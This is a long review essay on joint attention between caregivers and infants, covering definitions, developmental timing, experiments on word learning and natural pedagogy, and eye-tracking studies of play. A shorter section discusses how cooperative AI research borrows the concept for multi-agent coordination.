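# Joint attention between caregivers and children as a model for cooperative AI

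## What joint attention is and why AI researchers borrow it

Joint attention is two people attending to the same object or event. Many researchers use a stricter definition that also requires both people to be aware that they are sharing attention. Developmental psychologists have studied the ability for about fifty years, mainly because they suspect it helps young children learn from their caregivers, especially when learning words. By the late 1990s, roboticists were borrowing the idea for machines that interact with people. More recently, other AI researchers have tried to build a version of it into software agents that must work with a partner.

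A mother and her one-year-old are on the floor with some toys, including a rubber duck. The mother turns her head towards the duck and the child looks where she is looking, which is gaze following. If she turned or pointed to draw the child's attention, psychologists also call the child's look responding to joint attention. Later, the child picks up the duck and holds it out for her to see, which is initiating joint attention. If the child had held out a wind-up toy just to get her to restart it, most psychologists would score that as a request instead. The mother catches the child's eye, says the child's name and adds, "This is a duck!" The eye contact and the name are ostensive signals, cues that mark what follows as meant for the listener. Her sentence is a naming event, an utterance in which the caregiver names an object that is present.

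Whether a caregiver and child count as sharing attention depends on the definition used. In *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) scored the same play sessions under two definitions. Gaze overlap means that both partners look at the same object at the same time, whether or not either is aware of the overlap. The researchers required it to last at least half a second and ignored caregiver glances away of up to 0.3 seconds. Coordinated joint attention requires behavioural evidence that the partners are aware of sharing attention. One partner makes a bid to share attention, the other responds within five seconds, and the first confirms the response within another five with a look, a touch or a word. The shared focus must last at least three seconds.

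Now suppose the child is already staring at the duck when the mother looks at it and names it. The child stares for two more seconds and crawls off. The episode counts under the gaze-overlap definition, since two seconds is more than long enough. It doesn't count as coordinated joint attention, because the child didn't respond to the mother, she had no response to confirm, and the episode was too short. An episode can also be coordinated joint attention without meeting the gaze-overlap definition. Suppose the child holds up the duck while watching the mother's face, she pats it while watching the child, the child shakes it at her, and they carry on like this for a while. This includes a bid, a response and a confirmation, since hands and voices count, but the two may never look at the duck together for half a second.

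Researchers also use other definitions. *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads* (Graham et al., 2021) lists studies that required eye contact between the partners but no object. The definitions vary partly with the equipment. *Modeling joint attention from egocentric vision* (Peters, Amatuni et al., 2021) distinguishes "macro-level" research, which measures attention over seconds and minutes and requires signs of awareness, from "micro-level" research, which uses head-mounted cameras and eye trackers. Micro-level researchers check every video frame, often thirty a second, to see whether parent and child are looking at the same thing.

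### When infants start

Modern research on joint attention begins with a two-page paper in *Nature*, *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant* (1975). Scaife and Bruner studied how far infants follow a change in an adult's gaze during their first year, because a mother can single out much more of the surroundings for an infant who responds to her signals than for one who ignores them. Most infants aged eight to ten months followed the adult's line of sight, as did all of those aged eleven to fourteen months. According to *Coordinating attention requires coordinated senses* (2020), Bruner and his colleagues used the term "joint attention" for infants' growing capacity to share experiences of objects with other people and to learn what words mean.

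*Social cognition, joint attention, and communicative competence from 9 to 15 months* (Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello, 1998) followed 24 infants over seven monthly visits. The infants reliably began to share attention with an adult first, then to follow the adult's attention, and then to direct it. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* (Moll and colleagues, 2021) describes these skills as emerging rapidly and all in place by twelve months.

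Other researchers give much earlier ages. *Joint attention in autism*, a 2026 review of assessment methods, reports that responding to joint attention may begin at two to four months. Sander and colleagues cite an experiment in which the brains of five-month-olds reacted differently to a shift of gaze depending on whether eye contact had come first. Most of this disagreement arises because the researchers were timing different behaviours.

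A study of 55 infants in Valencia shows as much within a single group of babies. Montagut-Asunción, D’Ocon-Giménez and Pastor-Cerezuela (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy*, tested them at eight, twelve and eighteen months. At eight months the infants already switched their gaze back and forth between a toy and the examiner about 14 times a session, and this number hardly moved afterwards. Pointing, showing and giving averaged 0.2 a session at eight months, 5.8 at twelve and 8.5 at eighteen. The average score for following a cue to something distant, such as a picture on the wall, went from 14 to 69 to 86. So a psychologist who accepts gaze alternation will report that eight-month-olds have joint attention, and a colleague who waits for pointing will put it at around a year, and both could be describing the same child. (Only 30 infants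 came to the last session, though the ones who dropped out had scored much like the rest at the start.)

Even with a strict definition, it is uncertain how much time children spend in joint attention. In *Developmental Trajectories and Sequential Analysis of Triadic Joint Attention*, Nilsson Gerholm, Kallioinen and von Rosen (2026) filmed 14 Swedish children playing with a parent between nine months and three years. They counted an episode only if it included a bid for attention, at least three seconds of common focus and an overt sign that the partners knew they were sharing it. These episodes filled 7.5% of the play time at nine months, 47% at eighteen months and 76% at three years. Five of the children started an episode themselves at nine months, and all of them did from fifteen months. Bakeman and Adamson's 1984 study of 28 children, which set the pattern for this kind of research, found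 only 26.6% at eighteen months. Nilsson Gerholm and colleagues suggest that parents may play differently now, that results may differ between Sweden and the United States or between a studio and a home, and that annotators in different laboratories may apply the criteria differently. Nobody has tested these explanations, so for now the rise with age is far safer to rely on than any of the percentages.

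### Degrees of awareness

The strict definitions don't specify what being "aware of sharing" means. Perapoch Amadó (2025), in *Who Leads and Who Follows*, contrasts researchers who define joint attention as just looking where someone else is looking with those who insist that the two must "know together" that they are attending to the same thing. Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, argue that the term covers several different skills, and they propose four levels: monitoring, common, mutual and shared attention.

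The duck example roughly illustrates each. In monitoring attention, the mother watches the child look at the duck, but the child doesn't know she is watching. In common attention, each has noticed the other looking at the duck, but they don't interact. In mutual attention, they engage with each other as well as with the duck. Shared attention adds communication: one of them looks up and smiles or says something about the duck, and the other responds.

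Each level has a corresponding level of common knowledge, meaning what each partner can take the other to know, and to know that they both know. The scheme's key distinction is between observing a person and dealing with that person as "you". Siposova's doctoral thesis, *Attending and knowing together*, also connects the levels with the obligations they can support, which is the part most relevant to cooperation. For example, you have more reason to rely on someone who has made eye contact with you over a shared task than on someone you only saw looking at it.

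### How it might help a child learn words

Psychologists who favour an associative account think a child learns a word by repeatedly hearing it while looking at the object it names, and need not understand anything about the caregiver's mind. The child hears "duck" while looking at the duck, and hears it again on other days with different objects around. The possible meanings narrow because the duck is what these occasions have in common. A caregiver who follows the child's gaze and names what the child is looking at makes such occasions more frequent.

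Social-pragmatic accounts go back to Jerome Bruner, and their current form owes most to the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Tomasello (2007) recounts that Bruner grounded infants' first communicative acts in social routines with adults that the infants already found meaningful, called joint attentional formats. Bathing, feeding and playing with the duck could all be examples. On this view, the child works out what words mean by reading the caregiver's intentions. Besides looking at the same object, the child has to grasp that the caregiver means to connect this word with it.

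During ordinary play the two accounts predict nearly the same behaviour, since a mother who says "duck" is usually looking at the duck, often holding it, and means the child to hear. Their predictions differ when the child is looking at something other than what the mother means. If the child is looking at a ball while the mother peers into a box and says "duck", a child who only pairs sounds with sights should attach the word to the ball, while one who reads her intention should want to know what is in the box. The predictions also differ when the child is looking at the right object but has no reason to think the word was meant for anyone in the room.

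Peters and colleagues suspect that toddlers can be aware, to varying degrees, of sharing attention without checking anyone's eyes, since a parent's hands on the toy already show much of what the parent is attending to. If so, some of what is coded as "mere" gaze overlap may involve more social understanding than the coding scheme was designed to detect.

What an engineer needs to build depends on which side of the dispute is right. If overlap is enough, a learning system needs words and images that arrive together at the right moments, and perhaps a way to point its camera where the teacher is looking. If the learner has to work out what the teacher means, the system also needs some model of the teacher, which is much harder to build.

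Two measures come up often in the evidence on either side. In the Early Social Communication Scales, an examiner spends 30 to 40 minutes with the infant over toys and social games, and trained coders then score the video. They score initiating joint attention separately from responding to it, and simple behaviours such as alternating gaze separately from gestures such as pointing. Because the infant's partner is an examiner, the scores measure the child's skills rather than the family's habits.

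Researchers mostly measure vocabulary with a parent checklist, usually a version of the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory. Parents tick the words their child understands (receptive vocabulary) and those the child also says (expressive vocabulary). The British version that Sander and colleagues used has 396 words. A checklist is cheap and, unlike a laboratory visit, covers the child's whole day. But it relies on parents' judgement, and parents of one-year-olds can probably judge what their child says more accurately than what their child understands.

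### What AI researchers hope to get from it

Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that can find and achieve joint gains with people and other AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), an early statement of the programme, sorts the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems.

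Joint attention is mostly relevant to understanding and communication. In discussing communication, Dafoe and colleagues describe common ground, the background knowledge that partners presume they share, and point out that humans spend their early years learning to use words in ways their families will understand. The example of the mother and the duck fits their description of teaching, in which the more capable agent changes its behaviour so that the student learns better. They count learning to be taught as part of the skill.

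Better information doesn't help with a commitment problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players understand the situation perfectly and each still gains by betraying the other. The mother and child want the same outcome, so findings about them may not carry over to partners with conflicting interests, who have reason to mislead each other, possibly even about what they are attending to.

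Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulated world by trial and error and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. "Attention" in such a program is a calculation and involves no head movement. An attention map is the set of weights a neural network gives to the parts of its input, such as the squares of an image. In the agents that Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) built for *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, the weights across the image sum to one, so more weight on one square leaves less for the others. Lee and colleagues rewarded their agents for matching one another's maps, and they acknowledge that this is not directly equivalent to human joint attention.

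*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains self-play and cross-play with a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five without explicit communication. A pair that trains together may settle on always taking the green card, while a pair from a separate training run may settle on purple. In self-play, researchers test agents with the partners they trained with, and both pairs score perfectly. In cross-play, they test one agent from each pair together, and the two fail every time, whereas agents picking at random would match one time in five.

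Researchers want zero-shot coordination, meaning that an agent can work with an unfamiliar partner without prior practice or agreement. Benintendi and colleagues argue that people would manage the card game by looking at the card they intend to take and tracking the other person's gaze until they converge. Strangers can do this because neither has to know the other's habits in advance.

AI researchers hope joint attention will help agents in two ways. An agent may learn faster from a partner who already knows the task, as a child learns from a caregiver. Agents may also cooperate better, even without a teacher. Lee and colleagues pursued both goals in one paper, reasoning that joint attention serves both purposes in humans.

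Joint attention may well help with both learning and coordination, but the two claims need different evidence. The mother knows the word and the child doesn't, so success means that the child learns it after fewer hearings. In the card game, neither player has anything to teach, and any card will do as long as both choose it. Even conclusive evidence that joint attention speeds word learning wouldn't show that it helps the players choose the same card. The relevant human evidence comes from experiments in which children have to decide whether to rely on a partner, like those in Siposova's thesis.

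## Controlled experiments on naming, eye contact and teaching

A caregiver can try to teach a child the word "duck" by waiting until the child looks at the duck and then naming it, or by holding up the duck and naming it while the child is busy with something else. The second approach may also lead to joint attention, but only if the child shifts attention to the duck. The best-known evidence that waiting works better comes from two small studies in Tomasello and Farrar's *Joint attention and early language* (1986).

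In the first study, Tomasello and Farrar filmed 24 children with their mothers at 15 months and again at 21 months, and picked out the episodes in which both were focused on the same thing, usually a toy. During these episodes mother and child both talked more, their conversations ran longer, and the mothers used shorter sentences. Children tended to have larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers often referred to things the child was already attending to, and smaller ones if their mothers often used words to redirect them. Nothing the researchers measured outside the episodes was related to the children's language.

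This correlation could also arise because some children say little and flit from toy to toy, and their mothers redirect them more for that reason. So in the second study an adult tried to teach new words to ten 17-month-olds, naming some objects while the child was already focused on them and naming others to draw the child's attention to them. The children learned the words better when they were already focused on the object. A mother's habits can't explain that, because the same children heard both kinds of naming from the same adult.

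That experiment tested only ten children, but its result has held up. Dunham, Dunham and Curwin (1993), in *Joint-attentional states and lexical acquisition at 18 months*, also found that infants learned a new word better when the adult followed their attention than when the adult tried to switch it. We can't tell from either experiment how many fewer times a child would need to hear a word if the caregiver waited for the child to look at the object before naming it.

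These experiments also reveal little about the mechanism, since both accounts of word learning described earlier predict the same result. One account is that children pair what they hear with what they see, and a redirected child may still be looking at the old toy when the adult says the word. The other is that children work out what the adult means, which is easier when the adult means the thing they already have in mind. It is also possible that children learn less about a toy they didn't choose.

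### When the speaker means a different toy

The psychologist Dare Baldwin designed experiments to distinguish between the two accounts. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested 48 infants in three age groups of 14 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 to 19 months. All heard made-up names for unfamiliar toys. In follow-in naming, the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was looking at. In discrepant naming, the experimenter looked at and named a different toy while the infant was still attending to the first.

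Afterwards, half of the infants had to find the toy that went with the word ("Where's the peri?"). The other half were asked which toy they liked, as a control, because an infant who reaches for a favourite toy will sometimes appear to have learned a word.

In discrepant naming, a child who only pairs sounds with sights will wrongly attach the word to the toy in front of them. A child might also learn nothing, for example if they notice a mismatch but can't resolve it.

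The youngest infants formed no stable link between word and toy, even in follow-in naming. Infants of 16 to 17 months could learn from follow-in naming but couldn't pick out the right toy after discrepant naming, and only the oldest group could do both. Only half of the infants answered the question about the word, so each age group's result rests on about eight children, too few to establish the exact month when each ability appears. Baldwin had already reported something similar in *Infants' contribution to the achievement of joint reference* (1991), where infants of 16 to 19 months mostly avoided the predictable mistake. This is a problem for the simplest associative account, which implies that they should always make it.

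A more complex associative explanation is still possible. The older infants may hear the word, look up, follow the experimenter's gaze to the other toy, and associate the word with what they now see, without understanding anyone's intentions. Between 14 and 19 months, children would then be getting better at looking at the right toy in time to make the association.

Baldwin tried to rule this out in another experiment, also published in 1993, by hiding the toys. Samuelson, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with children aged 16 to 18 months and describe the procedure in *Grounding Word Learning in Space* (2011). The experimenter shows the child one new toy on the left side of a table, takes it away, shows another on the right, and repeats this several times. Out of the child's sight, the experimenter then puts each toy in its own opaque bucket and sets one bucket on each side of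 the table. The experimenter looks into one bucket and says "Modi!"

The toy from the *other* bucket comes out first, so it is the first toy the child sees after hearing the word. After the child has examined both toys, the experimenter puts them in a clear container and asks for the modi. A child who attached the word to the next thing in view would hand over the wrong toy. Children in Baldwin's study reliably handed over the right one. So did children in Samuelson and colleagues' study, who were correct on 73% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

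For another twelve children, Samuelson and colleagues changed only the toys' positions, swapping their sides partway through the first stage, before the buckets appeared. The experimenter still looked into a bucket and named the toy inside, but these children chose correctly only 48% of the time. Samuelson and colleagues concluded that children solve the task by linking both the toy and the word to the same place on the table.

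Their next experiments removed more of the social situation. With no buckets at all, the experimenter pointed at the bare patch of table where one toy had been and said the name, and children chose that toy on 72% of trials. When the experimenter held out a hand to one side, snapped their fingers in the air and said the name, children chose the toy from that side on 67% of trials. Finally, the experimenter pointed at a visible toy and named it, but the toy was now on the opposite side of the table from where the child had first seen it. Only 41% of choices were correct, no better than guessing, compared with 79% among children who hadn't seen the toys beforehand.

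The swapped-sides result is weaker evidence than Samuelson and colleagues claim. Even a child who reads intentions perfectly has to know which toy is in the bucket. After a swap, the child can't tell until the toys come out, and by then must also remember which bucket the experimenter looked into. The last result is harder to explain away. Pointing at a visible toy and naming it is about as clear as an adult can be, yet a mismatch in location was enough to spoil the learning.

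This makes success with the buckets poor proof of mind-reading. It doesn't restore the simplest associative account either, since the children were connecting a word with something they couldn't see at the time. A speaker's eyes and hands may help in large part because they direct the child to a region of space. In a further experiment, Samuelson and colleagues found that children learned words better when their parents happened to keep each object in a consistent place while naming it.

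### Hearing a word from nobody in particular

In a later experiment, Baldwin and colleagues tested whether children learn a word that doesn't seem meant for anyone in the room. In one condition, a hidden adult, whom the child believed to be on the phone, said a new word just as the child was attending to a new toy. When asked about the word afterward, the children seemed to have learned it only if the speaker had been present and attending to the toy with them.

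Bannard and Tomasello (2012), in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, suspected that the answer depended on the test. Each of 32 German two-year-olds heard toys named in two ways. In one, an adult at the table looked at the toy with the child and named it three times in half a minute. In the other, the adult at the table kept quiet while a second adult behind a screen, apparently chatting to her grandmother, said the name three times. The second adult watched the child on a monitor so that her timing was just as good.

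Bannard and Tomasello then tested the same children in two ways. When asked to point to the named toy, the children chose correctly 64% of the time if they had learned the word from the adult at the table and 48% if they had overheard it. But when the two toys appeared on screens and a recorded voice asked where the named one was, the children looked more at the right toy after hearing the word in both cases. The increase was about six percentage points for words they had learned face to face and about eight for words they had overheard.

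These shifts are small, and looking at the right toy after hearing the word was only just above chance. Still, the children had apparently linked the word to the toy without any shared attention to it. Bannard and Tomasello suggest two kinds of learning: forming an association, which is enough to guide where children look, and coming to treat the word as a name that people use with each other, which children need in order to point when asked. If they're right, some of the old dispute is about which test to believe. Shared attention would do little to speed up forming associations but would help children learn usable words a good deal faster.

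### Why it is hard to isolate gaze

In all of these experiments, the adult does several things at once. In Bannard and Tomasello's experiment, the adult was visible, nearby, friendly and looking at the toy, and any of these might have helped. Infants who follow gaze readily also tend to have larger vocabularies later, but this correlation can't establish what gaze itself contributes. Establishing that requires an experiment that changes the adult's gaze and keeps everything else the same.

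*Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021) reviews 77 articles on eye gaze and early language learning, and repeatedly criticises researchers for not separating the effect of gaze from that of other cues. Its clearest example is an experiment in which Hirotani and colleagues taught new words to infants of 18 to 21 months. In the joint-attention condition, the adult made eye contact and spoke in a positive tone. In the other, the adult avoided eye contact and spoke in a neutral tone. When infants later met a word from the first condition paired with the wrong object, their brains produced a late electrical response like the one adults show to a word that doesn't fit, so they had learned something. But a warm voice alone may make an infant more alert, and because eye contact and tone always changed together, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

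In a more tightly controlled experiment, Houston-Price and colleagues showed 15-month-olds recorded videos of a woman turning her head and eyes towards one of two objects while a loudspeaker played the name. Using recordings prevented the unintentional cues a live experimenter might give in response to the child, such as smiling at the right moment or leaning in when the child hesitates. The infants still learned which name went with which object. Çetinçelik and colleagues regard this as good evidence that the direction of a person's gaze can drive word learning, but they want to see the single study repeated. The woman's head also turned along with her eyes, so the infants could have followed her head alone.

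Following an adult's gaze isn't enough for children to learn a word, either. According to the same review, infants of 12 to 18 months in one study followed a stranger's gaze as well as their caregiver's, but linked words to objects only when following the caregiver. In another experiment, 18-month-olds followed a robot's gaze but didn't learn the names it gave objects, though they learned from a person. Graham and colleagues had an adult look at an empty spot, say a name and only then put the object there. Two-year-olds followed the adult's gaze as well as when the object was there from the start, but they didn't learn the word.

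In each of these cases, children followed gaze without learning the word. The last is especially informative because Graham's late object should have been enough if two-year-olds only needed to be facing the right way when the word and the object appeared. The comparison with the bare patch of table in the Samuelson experiments is imperfect, since those children were younger and already knew which toy belonged there. Age also seems to matter. Moore and colleagues lit up and rotated one toy while an adult looked at the other and named it. At 24 months, children linked the word to the toy the adult was looking at. At 18 months, they learned the word only when the adult looked at the toy that lit up and rotated.

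### Natural pedagogy

Infants may learn from an adult's gaze only after a sign that the adult is addressing them, which would explain why gaze only sometimes teaches them. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed this in *Natural pedagogy* (2009). In their theory, infants are innately sensitive to a small set of ostensive signals: direct eye contact, infant-directed speech (the sing-song way adults talk to babies), and an adult responding in turn to what the infant does. They propose that these signals lead infants to expect to learn something about whatever the adult turns to next.

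Under this account, very young infants have more ability than the associative account assumes, but need less than the social-pragmatic account requires. A baby can treat eye contact as the start of a lesson without working out what the adult has in mind.

The theory also has implications for what infants learn. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, nine-month-olds watched an adult either just reach for an object or greet them, make eye contact and point at it. The infants remembered which object it was but not where it had been after the greeting, and the reverse after the reach. That makes sense if teaching is mostly about kinds of things, because an object's appearance usually lasts longer than its location. But a similar experiment by Okumura and colleagues reproduced only the result after the greeting.

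Most of the argument has been about gaze following, where the theory is easy to test. If infants follow gaze because they think they are being addressed, they should follow it after an ostensive signal but not after something merely eye-catching. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed infants of about six months videos of a woman who turned to look at one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze if she had first made eye contact or spoken to them in infant-directed speech. They didn't reliably follow it if an animation had played over her face to catch their attention instead. Hernik and Broesch later got the same result with infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* takes this as a sign that the effect doesn't depend entirely on Western parenting.

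The animation is the weak point because it hides the woman's face and may leave the infant wondering where it went after it vanishes. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) used shivering as a control, to draw infants' attention to the woman herself without addressing them. In these videos, the woman kept her eyes down and shook her head rapidly from side to side for about two seconds before turning to a toy. In other videos she made eye contact, nodded, did both at once, or did nothing. Twenty-two six-month-olds watched four videos of each kind while an eye tracker recorded which toy they looked at first.

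The infants followed her gaze after eye contact but not when she had done nothing, as Senju and Csibra would predict. They also followed it after the shivering, and the effect was nearly as large as for eye contact (0.89 standard deviations against 0.94). The effects of both kinds of nodding fell just short of statistical significance. The infants had looked at the woman's head for about 1.2 seconds when she did nothing and about 1.5 seconds in every other condition. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that anything interesting a person does will hold an infant's attention and make gaze following more likely, and that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false".

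Twenty-two babies with four trials each provide limited evidence for that conclusion. The statistical tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only deviations in the expected direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, the result for eye contact would still have been narrowly significant at the conventional threshold, but the result for shivering would have narrowly missed it.

In *Gaze following is not dependent on ostensive cues*, Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett (2018) therefore ran a larger experiment with 94 six-month-olds. Each infant saw only one kind of video, so that the feeling of being addressed when the woman made eye contact couldn't carry over into a trial where she shivered. Infants again followed gaze both with and without signs of communicative intent. This is better evidence than the first study, although Gredebäck and Fawcett worked on both.

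The largest study to use Senju and Csibra's method can't settle the matter, because it compared monolingual with bilingual infants and didn't compare eye contact with shivering. Byers-Heinlein and colleagues' *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants* (2021) tested 322 infants in 11 laboratories across eight countries, 93 of them aged six to nine months and the rest twelve to fifteen. The older infants followed gaze faster and more accurately, and growing up with two languages made little difference to how well infants followed it. Gaze following itself therefore replicates across laboratories, which can't be said of many findings about infants.

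### What the theory's defenders can still say

In *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts*, Ishikawa, Senju and colleagues (2022) compared eye contact, shivering and no cue in 41 infants aged six to nine months, and recorded their heart rates. They also varied whether the infants had reason to rely on the woman in the video. Beforehand, half of the infants had seen an object appear on the side she looked to, while the other half had always seen it appear on the opposite side. The table shows the percentage of infants' first looks that went to the toy she turned to, where chance is 50%.

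| What infants had seen the woman do before | Eye contact | Shivering | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked to where objects appeared | 67% | 61% | 60% |
| Looked to the wrong side | 65% | 47% | 48% |

Eye contact produced more gaze following than shivering did, and it was the only cue that worked for a woman who had been looking the wrong way. That supports a weaker version of the theory, in which eye contact is especially effective but isn't the only thing that works. Infants who had seen the woman look the right way followed her gaze even when she gave no cue, so her track record partly substituted for an ostensive signal. This result, shown in the top row, counts against the strong version of the theory.

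The heart-rate data can also be interpreted in two ways. Infants' hearts sped up slightly after eye contact, by less than one beat a minute on average, and the size of the increase predicted whether they would follow the woman's gaze. Once Ishikawa and colleagues took heart rate into account, neither eye contact nor the woman's reliability had any further effect. They read the increase as a sign that the infant expects a reward from looking. It could equally mean that eye contact makes infants more alert, which is close to what Szufnarowska and colleagues had argued. Eye contact can't have worked just by making infants watch the face for longer, though, because they looked at it equally long whatever the woman did. As Ishikawa and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't manipulate heart rate, so its causal role is inferred from a statistical model.

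Brain recordings provide a different defence. Parise and Csibra found that eye contact and infant-directed speech produced overlapping responses in the frontal regions of five-month-olds' brains, although one signal is visual and the other is a sound, so they share no surface features. Both signals together produced no larger response than either alone. Parise and Csibra reasoned that if the response were just extra attention, two signals should have produced more of it than one. They think the infants' brains were registering that somebody was addressing them, which both signals indicate.

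Çetinçelik and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2019 and tentatively concluded that eye gaze helps learning more than other ways of getting a child's attention. They doubt that gaze has this advantage from the start. They suggest that infants gradually come to treat it as communicative, mostly between nine and twelve months, and can use it to learn names in an adult-like way only at about two years. This would explain how six-month-olds can follow a shivering woman's gaze while two-year-olds can still be selective about whom they learn words from. Accepting this explanation means giving up the claim that eye contact has a special status from birth.

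### From looking at an object to remembering it

The dispute about shivering concerns where infants look. A defender of natural pedagogy can reply that the theory is about learning, and that getting a baby to glance at a toy is only the first step. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (Michel and Thiele, 2025) reviewed two decades of experiments on this kind of learning.

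In the usual procedure, the infant watches a person look at one of two toys, or at a single toy. After a short break with a blank screen or an animation, the toys come back without the person, sometimes alongside a new one. Babies tend to prefer what is new to them, so if they look longer at the toy the person ignored, researchers infer that they took in the other one well enough to lose interest in it. Infants show this pattern by four months, and recordings of their brain activity support the same inference.

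At four months, a social cue seems to work better than a mechanical one. Infants remembered an object better after a box with schematic eyes turned towards it, but not after a box with a checkerboard pattern did. The defenders' best evidence comes from infants of eight to nine months. In a series of experiments by Okumura and colleagues, a person shivered before turning to a toy, used infant-directed speech, or did neither. Only the infant-directed speech helped the infants remember the toy. Shivering may therefore direct an infant's gaze without helping the infant remember the toy.

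The evidence on eye contact is less consistent. Different experiments in the review found that eye contact improved infants' memory for an object at seven months but not five, at nine months but not four, at nine months but not twelve, and at eighteen months but not fourteen. One possible explanation is that very young infants cannot combine a face and an object, while older infants need no help with an easy task but still benefit from eye contact on a harder one. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and one experiment with infants of nine to ten months found no benefit even from combining eye contact, infant-directed speech and the infant's own name.

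Thiele and colleagues found that nine-month-olds remembered an object better after watching two other people make eye contact with each other and then look at it. This is one of the positive results, but it is also a problem for the theory because nobody was addressing the infants. Perhaps babies can learn from a lesson meant for someone else, but that is quite different from learning because a signal shows them that the lesson is for them.

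Michel and Thiele acknowledge that little is known about how long any of these memories last. In one experiment with twelve-month-olds, the effect appeared the first time they saw the toys again but was gone by the second. Remembering what a toy looks like for a few seconds presumably helps a child learn its name, but remembering the name a week later requires much more.

### The cost of teaching

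If children treat some of what adults do as lessons, they should draw conclusions from what the adult leaves out. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this with 85 preschoolers aged four to six. They built a pipe toy with four features: pulling one tube out of another made a squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, one part played musical notes, and one tube had a mirror inside.

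In the pedagogical condition, the experimenter told the child that she would show how the toy worked and then made it squeak. In the interrupted condition, she did the same but stopped immediately afterwards because she had something else to do. In the naive condition, she acted as though she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. In the baseline condition, she only drew the child's attention to the toy. Then she left the child to play with it.

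Children who received the full lesson concentrated almost entirely on the squeaker. Those in the other three conditions explored more broadly and found more of what the toy could do. The interrupted condition is the most useful comparison because those children saw the same demonstration, with the same signs that it was meant for them. Attention alone does not easily explain why children explored more when the teacher left early.

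Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasoning well. A teacher who knows the toy and wants to be helpful would show everything interesting about it, so if she shows only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. The argument is a case of Bayes' rule. Suppose a child starts out thinking it is 50% likely that the toy does something else, and that a helpful teacher would demonstrate any second function 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with others. The chance that there is a second function, given that she showed only one, is

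(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

So one short lesson lowers the child's estimate of the chance that the toy has other functions from 50% to about 9%, and further exploration hardly looks worth the trouble. Now suppose the adult found the squeak by accident. She would probably have shown only that function even if the toy had others, say 95% of the time. The same calculation then gives about 49%, so the child has learned almost nothing about the rest of the toy. A teacher who gets called away is more like the second case, because she might have gone on to show the light.

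In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child about the toy, but not after watching the adult teach another adult. This difference is hard to explain by the demonstration alone, but it fits the reasoning above. Another child probably knows about as much as the one listening, so both can learn from what the teacher leaves out. An adult might already know about the light and the music, so the teacher would have no reason to mention them.

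Exploring less after a lesson puts children at a disadvantage only when the lesson is incomplete. If the toy had only squeaked, the children who received the full lesson would have spent less time searching its pipes for functions that weren't there.

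## Eye-tracking studies of caregivers and infants at play

In the experiments described so far, the adult followed a script that fixed where to look and when to say the word. Parents at play don't do this, and an infant who can follow a gaze in the laboratory may seldom do so at home. *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* (Yu and Smith, 2013) used eye trackers worn by both parents and infants to record what they looked at during play.

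The caregiver and infant each wore a headset with two cameras, one filming the right eye in infrared and the other filming the scene ahead. An experimenter first got the wearer to look at a toy in 15 different places. Software used these as reference points to mark on the scene video where the wearer was looking, 30 times a second. A coder then went through the video frame by frame, noting whether the mark was on one of the toys, on the partner's face or somewhere else. Lining up the two records in time made it easy to find when their gazes overlapped.

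The 17 infants were 11 to 15 months old. Each sat at a small table opposite a parent, who sat on the floor so their eyes were level. They had three unfamiliar toys at a time and played for four minutes in all. Another eight infants refused to wear the headset, so nearly a third of those who started are missing from the results.

### Following hands instead of eyes

Infants looked at the toys 62% of the time and at the parent's face 12%. Parents looked at the toys 48% of the time and at the infant's face 37%, and they switched between the two almost twice as often as the infants did.

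Even so, both partners were looking at the same toy 33% of the time. If they had looked independently, with no favourite among the three toys, this would have been about 10% (0.62 × 0.48 ÷ 3). The 33% rises to 42% under the gaze-overlap definition given earlier, which ignores very brief glances away. By that definition, they looked at the same toy about seven times a minute, for two and a half seconds at a time. Infants looked first in 46% of these episodes and parents in 54%, and the other partner joined about a second later.

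The infants kept up with what their parents were looking at, even though they hardly looked at their parents' faces. Suppose the mother looks at the duck. To follow her gaze, the child has to look at her face, judge which way her eyes are pointing and search in that direction until they find the duck. This is hard when there are several objects in view. Yu and Smith cite evidence that even two-year-olds fail to follow eyes alone when more than two objects are close together.

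A child can follow a mother's attention by watching her hands. People generally look at an object just before they reach for it and keep looking while they handle it, so when the mother reaches for a toy duck, she is usually looking at it too. The child sees her hand close on the duck and looks at it, and the two are then looking at the same object without the child having checked her eyes. A hand is slower than a glance, but it stays in place longer and makes clear which object she means.

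At least one partner was holding a toy 93% of the time, so there was plenty of opportunity to use the hand route. In the two seconds before an infant joined a parent's look, the parent was more likely than usual to be holding the toy they were looking at. The proportion of infants looking at the parent's face also rose, but peaked at only 27%. The proportion of parents looking at the infant's face before joining the infant's look peaked at 54%, so parents may well have used the gaze route too.

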